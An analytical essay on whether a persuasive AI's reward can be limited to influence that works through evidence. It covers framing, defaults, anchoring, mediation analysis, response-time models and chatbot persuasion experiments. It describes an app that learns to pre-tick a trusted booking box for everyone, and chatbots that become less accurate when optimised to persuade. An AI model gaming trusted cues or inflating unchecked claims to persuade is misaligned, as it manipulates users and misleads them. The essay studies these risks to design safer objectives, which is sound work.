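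Some framing effects remain even when the choice of wording carries no information. Leong asked 439 students to imagine recruiting for a basketball team and to rate a player who had either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. Half of them read that a fellow recruiter had chosen the wording, and half that a computer had picked it at random. In both groups, students rated the player higher when they read "made 40%", and by about the same amount. Leong quotes a comparison by Sher and McKenzie that may explain this. Someone who knows that a person's faint smile comes from a nervous disorder may still get the impression that the person is happy.

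People did adjust in a game played by 73 pairs of students in *Friend or Foe?* (Leong and McKenzie, 2018). One player chose a frame and the other guessed what it implied. When both players scored for a correct guess, the frames were informative and the guessers relied on them. When the first player scored only for wrong guesses, first players stopped choosing frames systematically and guessers stopped drawing inferences from them. Players got feedback after every round, so people may need experience with an unhelpful speaker before they stop trusting the wording, and an explanation doesn't seem to be enough.

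Suppose an app learns its wording from booking rates, finds that "survival" always brings in more bookings, and uses it for every treatment. The wording now carries no information, so the patient's estimate should stay at 0.5. A patient who is used to human doctors still moves to 0.64. Everything in the patient's head, including the inference, is the same with the app as with a doctor. Whether the inference is sound depends on how the sender picks words, which a model of the patient alone doesn't include.

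### Pre-ticked boxes

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared how often people took an option when they had to opt out of it and when they had to opt in. Making the option the default raised take-up by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. The effect varied a great deal, and was clearly positive in 46 datasets, unclear in ten and reversed in two.

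Jachimowicz and colleagues consider three reasons people may keep a default. They may read it as a recommendation from whoever set it (endorsement). They may find keeping it easier than changing it. Or they may feel that they already have the default option, so giving it up seems like a loss (endowment).

Like a frame, a default can convey information, because people can read it as an endorsement. Leong points out that policymakers who think people ought to be organ donors are more likely to make donation the default, so a citizen can infer something about their opinion from the form. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them, as one would expect if people treat defaults as advice. Someone who leaves a box ticked because it is easier may be acting sensibly, but hasn't learned anything about the option.

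To find out which mechanisms matter, two trained coders read each study's design and rated how strongly it was likely to trigger each one. Defaults had larger effects in studies rated higher for endorsement or endowment, while the ratings for ease made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence about what went on in people's minds, because the coders agreed only moderately on endorsement and ease, and the result for endowment became marginal under another estimation method. The studies also rarely varied effort the way real policies do. For example, Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, and later required a notarised statement.

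*The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments and a meta-analysis in which defaults had an advantage when people had to decide quickly, but little or none when they had longer. Hurried people may take the easy option without thinking. Or they may rely on the default as a recommendation because they have no time to check it, while people with more time replace it with better information. Both explanations predict the same result, so a developer can't use it to tell the two mechanisms apart.

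### How the same evidence can drive people apart

In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Supporters became more convinced that it deters crime, and opponents more convinced that it doesn't. Psychologists call this belief polarisation, and many took it as proof of bias because they assumed the same evidence can't support both sides.

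Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that people's beliefs can rationally move further apart after they see the same evidence. They use a small Bayesian network, a causal graph with probabilities attached, in which a study's result depends on whether the death penalty deters crime and on whether most experts think it does. Studies usually reach the correct answer when the experts are right, but are equally likely to reach either answer when the experts are wrong, because the experts' bias then works against the truth.

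| Does it deter? | Do most experts think so? | Chance that a study finds deterrence | Chance of one "yes" study, then one "no" study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| No | No | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The last column is the product of the chances of the two results, for example $0.9\times0.1$ in the top row. Conflicting studies are more likely when the experts are wrong, so they are evidence that the experts are wrong.

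Alice gives a probability of 0.8 that the death penalty deters crime and only 0.2 that most experts agree with her. If it does deter, her chance of seeing conflicting studies is $0.2\times0.09+0.8\times0.25=0.218$. If it doesn't, the chance is $0.2\times0.25+0.8\times0.09=0.122$. Her new belief is therefore

$$\frac{0.8\times0.218}{0.8\times0.218+0.2\times0.122}=0.88.$$

Bob starts with the opposite beliefs, at 0.2 and 0.8, and the same calculation takes him from 0.20 to 0.12. Both people accept every number in the table and follow Bayes's rule, yet their beliefs move further apart.

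Whether the two studies raise or lower Alice's confidence depends on what she believes about the experts. If she had thought there was a 0.8 chance that they agreed with her, the same studies would have lowered her confidence from 0.80 to 0.69. An app that has access only to her opinions on the death penalty before and after she reads the studies can't determine whether she is reasoning well.

Jern and colleagues don't claim that the people in the 1979 experiment reasoned like this, since nobody knows what they assumed about experts. They also prove that polarisation would be irrational in simpler networks. If a study's result depended only on whether the death penalty deters, Alice and Bob would have to shift their beliefs in the same direction.

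Their own experiment controlled what people assumed. The researchers showed 417 people a chart of how common four diseases were, followed by two contradictory test results. The diseases fell into two classes, and people judged which class the patient's disease belonged to. When Bayes's rule implied greater confidence in the initial diagnosis, and the researchers had pointed out that both tests couldn't be right, 43% of people became more confident, compared with 22% in a control condition where the rule implied no change. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less confident, contrary to the rule. The researchers call this "qualified support", which seems fair because responses shifted in the right direction but many people didn't follow the rule.

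The Bayesian defence also has a limit, which the philosopher Dorst emphasises in *Rational Polarization*. On standard assumptions, a rational person's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each is. Before Alice reads the two studies, she should see a 40% chance that they conflict, which would take her to 0.88; a 30% chance that both find deterrence, which would take her to 0.96; and a 30% chance that neither does, which would take her to 0.54. The weighted average is 0.80, where she started, so she can't rationally expect to become more convinced on average.

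Yet people can often predict which way their beliefs will move. Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* gives the example of ideological sorting, in which people gravitate towards others who share their politics. If Alice knows that reading a particular feed for a year will make her more confident in a claim whether or not it is true, then on the standard model the change is irrational. Dorst believes that such predictable polarisation can still be rational, but only if we give up some standard assumptions. For a developer, a drift that users could have predicted is better evidence of a fault than the fact that their beliefs moved apart.

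### Wishful thinking or prior belief

Researchers have trouble isolating motivated reasoning, an apparent bias in which people reach a conclusion because they want it to be true. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticises two standard experimental designs. In Outcome Switching, people evaluate a study whose methods are always the same but whose conclusion either suits their politics or doesn't. In Party Cues, they evaluate the same information with an endorsement from their own side or the other side. Tappin and colleagues argue that both designs often change other things that affect reasoning besides the motive, so a difference in responses doesn't show that the motive caused it.

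Prior belief is one such confound. Suppose a reader doesn't care whether a policy works but thinks there is an 80% chance that it does. The reader also thinks that half of all studies are sound and reach the right conclusion 90% of the time, and that the other half are flawed and no better than a coin toss. A sound study then has a 74% chance of finding that the policy works ($0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1$), while a flawed one has a 50% chance. If a study does find this, the reader should put the chance that it is sound at $0.74/(0.74+0.5)=0.60$. If an identical study finds the opposite, the chance is $0.26/(0.26+0.5)=0.34$. The reader puts more trust in the study that agrees with their prior belief, as a partisan would, despite having no preference about the result.

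Researchers disagree about how much motivated reasoning remains once such confounds are accounted for. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) concludes from earlier work that claims of pervasive or inevitable partisan bias aren't justified. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, says most scholars now agree that a successful test has to manipulate the motive itself, and argues that nobody has yet done this cleanly. A developer who adds an arrow labelled "wishful thinking" to the graph would have the same problem, and would have less control over users than an experimenter has over participants.

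People can also use party cues as a substitute for knowledge. In two large experiments, Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found that giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of the party's position, but getting them to think harder didn't. More effort should also have weakened that influence if cues act through quick, shallow thinking, as the dual-process view holds. The result makes more sense if people use the party's position as evidence about a policy they know little about, and need it less when they know more.

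### Shortcuts as a good use of limited effort

Two research programmes defend heuristics more generally. Gerd Gigerenzer takes the ecological view that whether a shortcut is rational depends on the environment in which it is used. He and Daniel Goldstein asked American and German students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego and guessed that the city they recognised was larger. This shortcut works because people hear more about large cities than small ones. It would stop working if enough advertising made San Antonio familiar to them too.

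Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths take a different approach, called resource-rational analysis. They ask which mental procedure a person should use, given that thinking costs time and effort. The best procedure is the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{value of the resulting decision}]-\text{cost of thinking}.$$

A procedure that makes systematic errors can be the better choice if a more accurate one would take more effort than the added accuracy is worth. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues have explained anchoring this way. Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just considered. On this account, people start from that number, adjust in steps, and stop when another step isn't worth the effort.

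For example, suppose someone starts 40 units away from the right answer, each step halves the error, and they lose one point for each unit of error left when they stop. The first four steps save 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 points. If each step carries a penalty of 3 points, the person should take three steps and stop with an error of 5. With a penalty of 12 points, they should stop after one step, with an error of 20.

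One objection is that a theorist who can choose the cost of a step can make almost any behaviour look rational, setting it at 12 if people are off by 20, or at 25 if they don't adjust at all. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that an unrestricted planner can reconcile any behaviour with any goal. The objection is much weaker if someone measures the cost separately, for instance by timing the steps, and then predicts how the error will shrink when accuracy is rewarded more. An app's booking records contain no such measurement.

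Even with a well-tested account of this kind, the developer wouldn't know whether to block the path. Someone with ten minutes for a pile of forms may do best by leaving every box on its default setting, but that policy also makes them easy to exploit.

### Anchoring on a random number

Anchoring is a good test of how far the defence of heuristics can go, because an experimenter can choose a number that carries no information. In the classic demonstration from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate. They had rigged the wheel to stop at 10 or 65, and the median estimates were 25 and 45 respectively. As far as the participants knew, the wheel had nothing to do with Africa, so no sensible inference from the number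 could explain the difference. Resource-rational analysis can explain why people adjust too little from a bad starting point, but that doesn't make the starting point informative.

Later experiments tested for the same effect on what people will pay. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy items such as a bottle of wine for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Students with higher digits then offered considerably more. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated this kind of experiment in 2012 and found little or no effect. In another experiment, 316 people rolled a ten-sided die to produce a random price and said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it. The random price had no detectable effect on the lowest price they would accept.

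One possible explanation is that people in some earlier experiments thought the number was informative. *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness* (Ioannidis, 2023) argues that the more people know about how an anchor was produced, the less they can read into it, and someone who rolls the die can read very little into the result. If this explanation is right, part of what psychologists called anchoring was a reasonable response to a number that seemed to come from an expert.

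Anchoring on factual estimates has replicated much better. Many Labs, a project that repeated well-known experiments in 36 samples of participants, found large effects on estimates such as the distance from San Francisco to New York. But some participants read that the distance was more than 1,500 miles and others that it was less than 6,000 miles, and they could reasonably take either figure as a hint. The effects that have replicated most convincingly are therefore not clear cases of error. The evidence for anchoring on numbers that people know to be random is mixed, at least for prices. Leong's students, who responded to a wording that a computer had supposedly picked at random, are a similarly good example of a response with no information behind it.

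### Which labels a developer could fix in advance

Some cues carry no information about an option's merits, regardless of who selects them. Examples are a number rolled on a die and, usually, the number of clicks it takes to cancel a subscription. A developer can label these cues as heuristic before training and hold them at their default value without discarding evidence. There are exceptions, such as the sentence users must type before deleting a repository, which slows them down but also serves as a warning that deletion is serious.

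Whether a response to a frame, default, party endorsement or suggested price should be labelled a bias depends on how the sender chose the cue. A suggested donation of $50 is informative if it is what most donors give, but not if the charity's software tried a hundred figures and kept the most profitable one. The donor sees the same figure either way. The software's developer knows which rule produced it, and so could label the cue by how the system selects it rather than by how people respond to it.

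That solution has a problem when training changes the rule. Suppose a quarter of the health app's users are at higher risk of the disease, and the clinic has been pre-ticking the booking box only for those users. A ticked box raises the chance of a booking from 0.2 to 0.5, entirely because users take it as their clinic's advice. The developer sees that the advice is sound, classifies the box as evidence, and lets the app choose whose boxes to tick.

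| Whose box the app ticks | Chance that a user with a ticked box is at raised risk | Average score if the box counts as evidence | Average score if the box is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users at raised risk | 100% | 0.275 | 0.2 |
| Everyone | 25% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

When the developer classes the box as evidence, the app gets the most reward by ticking it for everyone. A tick then gives no information about a user's own risk, but users still respond as if it did. The developer's label was correct when the clinic set the boxes, but training the app on that label made it wrong. Blocking the box removes the incentive to tick it for everyone, but the app then gets no credit for passing on good advice to the users who need it.

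The developer can avoid this choice by not letting the app control the cue. If the clinic keeps deciding whose boxes to tick, users can go on trusting the box, because the app's decision doesn't affect it. Similarly, the app could always report both how many patients survive and how many die. These fixes suit an app with a few boxes and percentages. But a chatbot chooses what to mention, what to compare it with and what to leave out in every sentence it writes, and each of those choices can leak information or appear to.

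## Can experiments measure how much influence runs through each mental path?

Whatever a developer decides to block, calculating the score requires an estimate of the influence through each path, and booking records alone don't provide one. Social scientists often have the same problem. For example, they may find that a news story changed people's opinions and want to know whether it did so by informing them or by frightening them. They usually use mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, or mediator.

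### Total, direct and indirect effects

Take fear as the mediator. Let $M_1$ be the fear a user would feel after a new message, and $M_0$ the fear the same user would feel after the default reminder. Let $Y_{t,m}$ be the user's choice after reading message $t$ (1 for new, 0 for default) with fear at level $m$. Then

$$\underbrace{Y_{1,M_1}-Y_{0,M_0}}_{\text{total effect}}=\underbrace{Y_{1,M_0}-Y_{0,M_0}}_{\text{direct effect}}+\underbrace{Y_{1,M_1}-Y_{1,M_0}}_{\text{indirect effect}}.$$

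The direct effect is the change in the booking rate when the message changes but fear stays at the level the default would have produced. The indirect effect is the change when only fear changes. With the affect path blocked, a message's score is the default's booking rate plus the message's average direct effect. In the original screening example, sending the statistics and the frightening story together raised the chance of a booking by 0.7, of which 0.3 was direct and 0.4 indirect. "Direct" only means "not through fear", so the direct effect would also include the effect of any white coat or ticked box in the message.

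The total can sometimes be divided in more than one way. If frightened people take in facts badly, as in the variant with the extra term $-0.4EF$, the combined message raises the chance of a booking by only 0.3. If the facts change first, while the user is still calm, they account for all 0.3 and the fear then adds nothing. If the fear changes first, it adds 0.4 and the facts then subtract 0.1. The split objective uses the first division because it holds fear at its default value.

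Each person reads only one message, so nobody observes $Y_{1,M_0}$, the choice a person would make after reading the new message but with the fear the old one would have caused. Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, estimate it with two statistical models. The first predicts fear from the message, and the second predicts the choice from the message and the fear. They then give the second model the new message and the fear that the first model predicts for the old one.

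This works only if nothing unmeasured affects both which message people receive and how they respond, which an experimenter can ensure by assigning messages at random. There must also be nothing unmeasured that affects both fear and the choice. Random assignment doesn't ensure this, because people who read the same message still differ in how much it frightens them, and they may also differ in other ways that affect their choice. If anxious people are easier to frighten and also more inclined to book a screening whatever message they read, the analysis will attribute to fear some bookings that temperament caused. Finally, the message must not affect any shared cause of fear and the choice, even one the researchers measure.

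### An experiment on immigration news

*What Triggers Public Opposition to Immigration?* (Brader, Valentino and Suhay, 2008) describes a 2003 experiment that comes close to the split graph, because it measured both an emotion and a belief. Of the 354 white, non-Latino American adults surveyed, 282 read a mock *New York Times* report on immigration, and the other 72 read about mobile phones and car crashes. The report stressed either the costs of immigration or its benefits, and showed either a Mexican immigrant named Jose Sanchez or a Russian named Nikolai Vandinsky. A graphic artist gave the two men identical bodies, clothes and backgrounds.

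Stressing costs increased opposition to immigration more than twice as much when the report showed Sanchez as when it showed Vandinsky. Participants could also have an email sent to Congress in favour of reducing immigration. When the report showed Sanchez, over 45% did so after reading about costs, 19 percentage points more than after reading about benefits. When it showed Vandinsky, the emphasis made no difference to how many did so.

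The researchers then looked for the mediator. When the picture showed Sanchez, a report that stressed costs raised anxiety about immigration by 1.8 points on a scale from 0 to 9, but with Vandinsky the rise was about a sixth as large and could have been due to chance. Stressing costs also strengthened the belief that immigration would do harm, but this effect didn't clearly depend on whom the picture showed. Brader and colleagues concluded that the ethnic cue acted through anxiety and not through beliefs about harm. They warned that people who respond this way are open to manipulation, since a picture can make them anxious even though it contains no information about the size of the threat.

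If that is right, the picture changed emotion without changing beliefs, as the split objective requires. But the evidence that beliefs did not change is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The extra effect of stressing costs when the immigrant was Mexican was 0.18 of the scale for anxiety and 0.06 of the scale for perceived harm, each with a standard error of 0.07. The data are therefore still compatible with an effect on beliefs as large as the one on anxiety.

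The anxiety scale also combined answers about feeling anxious, worried and angry, and the researchers acknowledge that it could be measuring negative feeling in general. The answers described feelings about increased immigration, so some people may have reported anger because they already opposed it, whereas the analysis assumes that the feeling came before the opinion.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

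Imai and colleagues re-analysed the experiment. They compared people who had read about costs and seen the Mexican immigrant with everyone who had read one of the other three versions, and estimated how much this raised the probability of wanting less immigration:

| Effect | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.195 | 0.067 to 0.324 |
| Indirect, through anxiety | 0.105 | 0.048 to 0.170 |
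| Direct | 0.090 | −0.021 to 0.209 |

If the assumptions hold, anxiety carried about 54% of the effect. The original analysis multiplied two regression coefficients to get 0.347, but that method is valid only when both models are linear, and these weren't. The last row matters most for the split objective, because a system rewarded for opposition to immigration would get credit for the direct effect, and the data can't rule out that this effect is zero.

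Imai and colleagues calculated how their estimate of the indirect effect would change if the assumption about hidden causes were false. A hidden cause that made people both more anxious and more opposed to immigration would produce a correlation between the errors of the two models. The confidence interval for the indirect effect includes zero once that correlation exceeds 0.34, and the estimate itself falls to zero at 0.43. The estimate from a framing experiment that some of the same researchers had re-analysed earlier was slightly more robust, falling to zero at 0.48.

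They also express this as the share of variation that a hidden cause would have to explain. The indirect effect changes sign if the share for anxiety multiplied by the share for opinion exceeds 0.07. A hidden cause that explained about 26% of the variation in each, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.5, would be enough. This doesn't seem far-fetched, because the models adjusted only for education, age, income and gender, not for people's political ideology or their views on immigration before reading. If such a cause reduced the indirect effect to zero, the whole 0.195 would be direct, and the split objective would give the story full credit.

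This calculation covers only hidden causes that the story doesn't affect, and the story probably does affect beliefs about harm. Someone who learns that immigration lowers wages may become anxious, and may also oppose immigration for that reason alone. The belief is then a recanting witness, and measuring it doesn't solve the problem. The comparison in the re-analysis makes this more likely, because two of the three other versions stressed benefits, and stressing costs had raised perceived harm.

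Without the assumption about hidden causes, the experiment shows very little about the paths. For the case in which mediator and outcome each take two values, researchers have worked out the full range of indirect effects that fit the data from such an experiment. The range always includes zero, so the experiment can't even show whether the effect through anxiety is positive or negative.

### Why randomising the mediator is not enough

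An experimenter might try to solve this by manipulating fear as well as the message. One experiment would measure how much the message changes fear, and another how much fear changes bookings. Multiplying the two results would give the indirect effect.

Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, agree that psychologists should use experiments to study mediators, but warn that some of the main difficulties remain. A manipulation meant for one mediator may also affect others. It may work on only some people, so the result applies only to them. People may also differ in how they respond, in which case multiplying averages from separate experiments can mislead.

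A numerical example from Imai and colleagues shows how badly the averages can mislead. Here it is in terms of the screening app, with four kinds of user:

| Share of users | Afraid after the story? | Afraid after the reminder? | What fear does | Effect of the story through fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Yes | No | Stops them booking | Loses a booking |
| 30% | No | No | Makes them book | None |
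| 10% | No | Yes | Stops them booking | Gains a booking |
| 30% | Yes | Yes | Makes them book | None |

The first experiment would find that the story raises the share of frightened users by 20 percentage points, from 40% to 60%. The second would find that frightening everyone raises bookings by 20 points, because fear makes 60% of users book and stops the other 40% from booking. Yet the story lowers bookings by 20 points through fear, because the people it frightens are mostly those whom fear deters.

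Fear is also hard to set at a chosen level. Imai and colleagues suggest influencing it instead, for example by giving a random half of each group a writing task that makes people more or less anxious. This can narrow the range of possible answers, but mainly for people whose anxiety responds to the task. An app that frightens a different set of people would need a different estimate. Rohrer and colleagues (2022), reviewing a popular kind of mediation model, say a single study can rarely settle questions about process.

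### Interventions with fat hands

The philosopher Markus Eronen thinks the difficulty extends beyond experimental design. In *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* (2018), he argues that interventions on psychological variables are likely to be "fat-handed", changing several variables at once. They are also likely to be "soft", shifting a variable without fully controlling it. He says researchers lack the tools to draw causal conclusions from interventions with both faults.

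A breathing exercise given to users before they read the frightening story has both. It lowers fear on average, but the story can raise it again. It may also improve concentration, take up some of their reading time, and suggest that something alarming is coming. Any of these could explain a fall in bookings. The experiment that the split objective describes would return each user's fear to exactly its default level and change nothing else except what follows from the lower fear. On Eronen's argument, there may be no such experiment.

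Measuring the side effects wouldn't help much either. In *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (2024), Eronen argues that many psychological concepts cover several states with different causes and effects. Patients who report "impaired concentration" may mean that their mind goes blank, that unwanted thoughts interrupt them, or that they drift off topic. A questionnaire that combines these into one variable doesn't measure any of them properly. Fear of screening could also cover several states. Dread of cancer may bring people to the clinic while fear of a painful test keeps them away, so two users with the same fear score could have fears with opposite effects. The developer would then have to specify which fear to hold at its default value.

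Psychologists don't always check that a manipulation changes what it is supposed to change. *The Theory Crisis in Psychology* (Eronen and Bringmann, 2021) gives the example of research on whether self-control runs out with use. In many experiments, people crossed off letters according to complicated rules, which was meant to use up their self-control. When another team later tested the task, they found no evidence that it affected self-control.

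Other philosophers are more optimistic. In *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, Rescorla (2018) holds that psychology already explains behaviour by describing how it would have differed if an intervention had changed a mental state. Rescorla draws examples from research on perception, where experimenters can often vary what people see in small, controlled steps, which is harder to do with dread.

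*Interventionism and mental surgery* (Kaiserman, 2018) discusses a related objection from John Campbell. Causal theorists often require an intervention to be "surgical", meaning that it cuts a variable off from its usual causes. Campbell argued that doing this to a psychological state would suspend the person's rational autonomy, and that the theory needs amending for psychology. This is awkward for a method meant to protect people's reasoning, because if a user's fear responds to good reasons, holding it fixed in an imaginary version of the user removes some of that responsiveness.

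Fat-handedness is a matter of degree, though, and researchers can compare several imperfect interventions with different side effects. If a breathing exercise, a calming drug and a change of background music all reduced fear equally and had the same effect on bookings, their side effects would be a less likely explanation for the change in bookings. Researchers could then roughly estimate the effect of fear. They would need a series of experiments for each kind of message, and the result might not hold for the messages a trained system invents.

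### Splitting the message instead of the mind

Robins and Richardson's nicotine-free cigarette suggests a different experiment, in which researchers vary the components of the message instead of trying to change fear. The effect of one component with the others held fixed is a separable effect. Let $a$ be 1 if the message contains the statistics, and $b$ be 1 if it has a frightening tone. The effect of the statistics in a calm message is

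$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{a=1,b=0}]-\mathbb{E}[Y_{a=0,b=0}].$$

Both terms are ordinary booking rates, so the app can measure them by sending each message to a random group of users and counting the bookings. This doesn't require measuring fear or imagining a user who is in two states at once.

To interpret this as the effect of the evidence path, the developer must also assume that the statistics affect the choice only through appraisal, that the tone affects it only through fear, and that the two components together have the same effect as the original message. Unlike the assumptions behind mediation analysis, much of this can be tested. If the tone acts only through fear, users should understand the statistics equally well in either tone. If the statistics act only through appraisal, adding them to a calm message shouldn't make anyone more afraid.

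Suppose the original booking formula holds, $0.2+0.3E+0.4F$, but the statistics are slightly frightening in themselves. Random groups of users get four versions:

| Statistics | Tone | Average fear | Bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Calm | 0 | 20% |
| Yes | Calm | 0.25 | 60% |
| No | Frightening | 1 | 60% |
| Yes | Frightening | 1 | 90% |

In a calm message, the statistics add 40 percentage points, but they also raise the fear reading by 0.25, so they don't act only through appraisal. The frightening tone adds 40 points by raising fear from 0 to 1. If fear's effect is proportional to its level, a rise of 0.25 adds about 10 points, and appraisal accounts for the remaining 30. This correction brings back some of the assumptions of mediation analysis, but the developer now has evidence that something is wrong. Without the correction, the app would earn reward for choosing the most frightening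 statistics it could find.

Brader and colleagues' experiment can also be read this way, since they varied the text and the picture separately. We can conclude that changing the immigrant's face and name changed how people responded to the same arguments, without assuming anything about hidden causes. The researchers also tried to keep the picture from conveying anything besides ethnicity. Eight judges had rated 40 photographs, and the two chosen faces differed clearly in apparent ethnicity but not in how wealthy, attractive, friendly or law-abiding the men looked.

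People who saw the picture of the Mexican immigrant still estimated the gap between Latin American and European immigration to be nearly seven percentage points larger. This change in belief didn't explain the rise in anxiety, but it means that the picture wasn't purely an emotional cue. The score for the text would also depend on which picture the developer chose as the default. Stressing costs had a strong effect on opposition to immigration when the picture showed the Mexican immigrant, but no statistically clear effect when it showed the Russian.

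The practical advantage for developers is that they can score the system on messages people really receive. Someone outside the system's control could rewrite each candidate message in a standard tone, send the rewrite to a sample of users, and use their booking rate as the score. Researchers have run a similar test on persuasive chatbots by telling them to argue without facts. The method fails when a rewrite can't separate a message's facts from their emotional effect, as with a frightening diagnosis. It also measures the effect of facts as the rewriter understands them, so a misleading selection of true facts would keep its full score.

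### What response times add

Another approach uses how long people take to choose. Drift-diffusion models, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, describe a quick choice between two options as a noisy path between two boundaries, one for each option. The person chooses the option whose boundary the path reaches first. The path's starting point represents any preference the person has before looking at the evidence, and its average speed, called the drift rate, represents how strongly the evidence favours one option. Boundaries that are further apart represent more caution, and another parameter covers the time spent seeing the question and pressing the button.

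Let the boundaries be at 0 for "no" and $a$ for "yes", the starting point at $z$ and the drift rate at $v$. With the noise scaled to 1, the chance of a "yes" is

$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{1-e^{-2vz}}{1-e^{-2va}},$$

or $z/a$ when the drift is zero. Suppose $a=2$. Someone with no initial preference and no drift starts at 1 and says yes half the time. A message could raise this to 70% by moving the starting point to 1.4, or by raising the drift rate to 0.42. A record of choices can't distinguish the two, but the average decision times can:

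| What the message changes | Chance of "yes" | Average time for "yes" | Average time for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 0.68 seconds | 1.21 seconds |
| Drift rate | 70% | 0.94 seconds | 0.94 seconds |

When "yes" has a head start, people reach "yes" quickly and "no" slowly. When only the drift changes, both answers take equally long in this simple version of the model. A developer could therefore use response times to estimate how much of a message's influence was in place before people considered the question, and how much came from how they took in information afterwards. These two parts may not correspond to a heuristic path and an evidence path.

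An experiment on motivated perception shows why that would be a mistake. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying motivated seeing* (2019), Yuan Chang Leong, Jamil Zaki and colleagues showed people images that blended a face with a scene and asked which was stronger. They gave people a financial reason to hope for one of them but also paid them for correct answers, so the best strategy was to ignore what they hoped for. People still tended to see what they wanted. In the model, a shifted starting point and a biased drift rate together explained this. Brain scans supported the distinction. The shift in starting point correlated with activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, before the image appeared, and the drift bias correlated with activity in areas that respond to faces or scenes.

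Wanting something to be true therefore changed how people took in the evidence. If the developer blocked influence on the starting point but allowed influence on the drift rate, a system could still earn reward by giving people a reason to hope for a conclusion and letting them misread the evidence.

The parameters are also hard to change one at a time. Rae, Heathcote and colleagues (2014), in *The Hare and the Tortoise*, found that telling people to hurry lowered the quality of the evidence they took in, as well as moving the boundaries closer together so that they decided on less evidence. Psychologists had long assumed that it only moved the boundaries. In experiments that use deadlines to separate intuition from deliberation, a hurried person may therefore be working with worse information as well as thinking less.

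Dutilh and colleagues (2019) tested how reliably researchers can identify what a manipulation did. Seventeen teams analysed the same 14 datasets without knowing what the experimenters had changed in each. The teams mostly reached similar conclusions, but their choice of model and method affected the answers. Jones and Dzhafarov (2014) found a more basic limit. If the drift rate can vary in any way from one choice to the next, the model can fit every possible pattern of choices and response times. Researchers can therefore use it to separate starting point from drift only if they assume a shape for that variation.

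Researchers usually fit these models to many choices per person, each made in a second or two. A developer could collect such data on whether people tap or dismiss notifications, but not on a screening appointment that someone considers for a week and books once every few years.

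## Which paths does the influence of persuasive AI take?

If chatbots persuade people mainly by giving them facts, a developer loses little by blocking the affect and heuristic paths, because a system would seldom gain from using them. Blocking those paths changes a great deal if emotional appeals and social pressure work better. Several recent experiments have compared how well chatbots persuade people with factual arguments and with other tactics.

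### Political opinions and the number of claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model about it for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

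The researchers gave the model one of eight instructions, chosen at random for each conversation. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as it could. Others were to tell stories, to recast the issue in moral terms, or to use deep canvassing, a style of sustained and respectful dialogue. The instruction to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. The second-best instruction moved opinions 1.4 points more than the basic one, while moral reframing and deep canvassing moved them less.

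The researchers also counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than ten otherwise. At that rate, the extra claims would correspond to about 4.5 points. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions.

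Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the instruction but not the number of claims, so the 0.30 is a correlation. An instruction to use facts may also make a model sound more confident or more serious. Even if the claims themselves persuaded people, they may not have done so through the evidence path. In the elaboration likelihood model, the number of arguments is a peripheral cue. Someone who hears 25 claims in nine minutes can't check them all, and may conclude that a side with so much to say is probably right. A longer list of claims would be more persuasive whether people weighed the claims carefully or used this shortcut.

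Many of the claims were also wrong. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of them as accurate overall. But the accurate share fell from 78% to 62% when the GPT-4o version above received the information instruction, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments. The errors seem to be a by-product of making more claims, because telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive. However, that instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it is a weak test of whether people notice falsehoods. In any case, an objective that left the evidence path open would have rewarded the information instruction even though it reduced accuracy.

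Optimising for persuasion had a similar effect. The researchers trained a separate model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, and had the chatbot send the best of at least 12 candidates. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive. It also added about one claim per conversation, although the researchers had not designed the selection to favour facts, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

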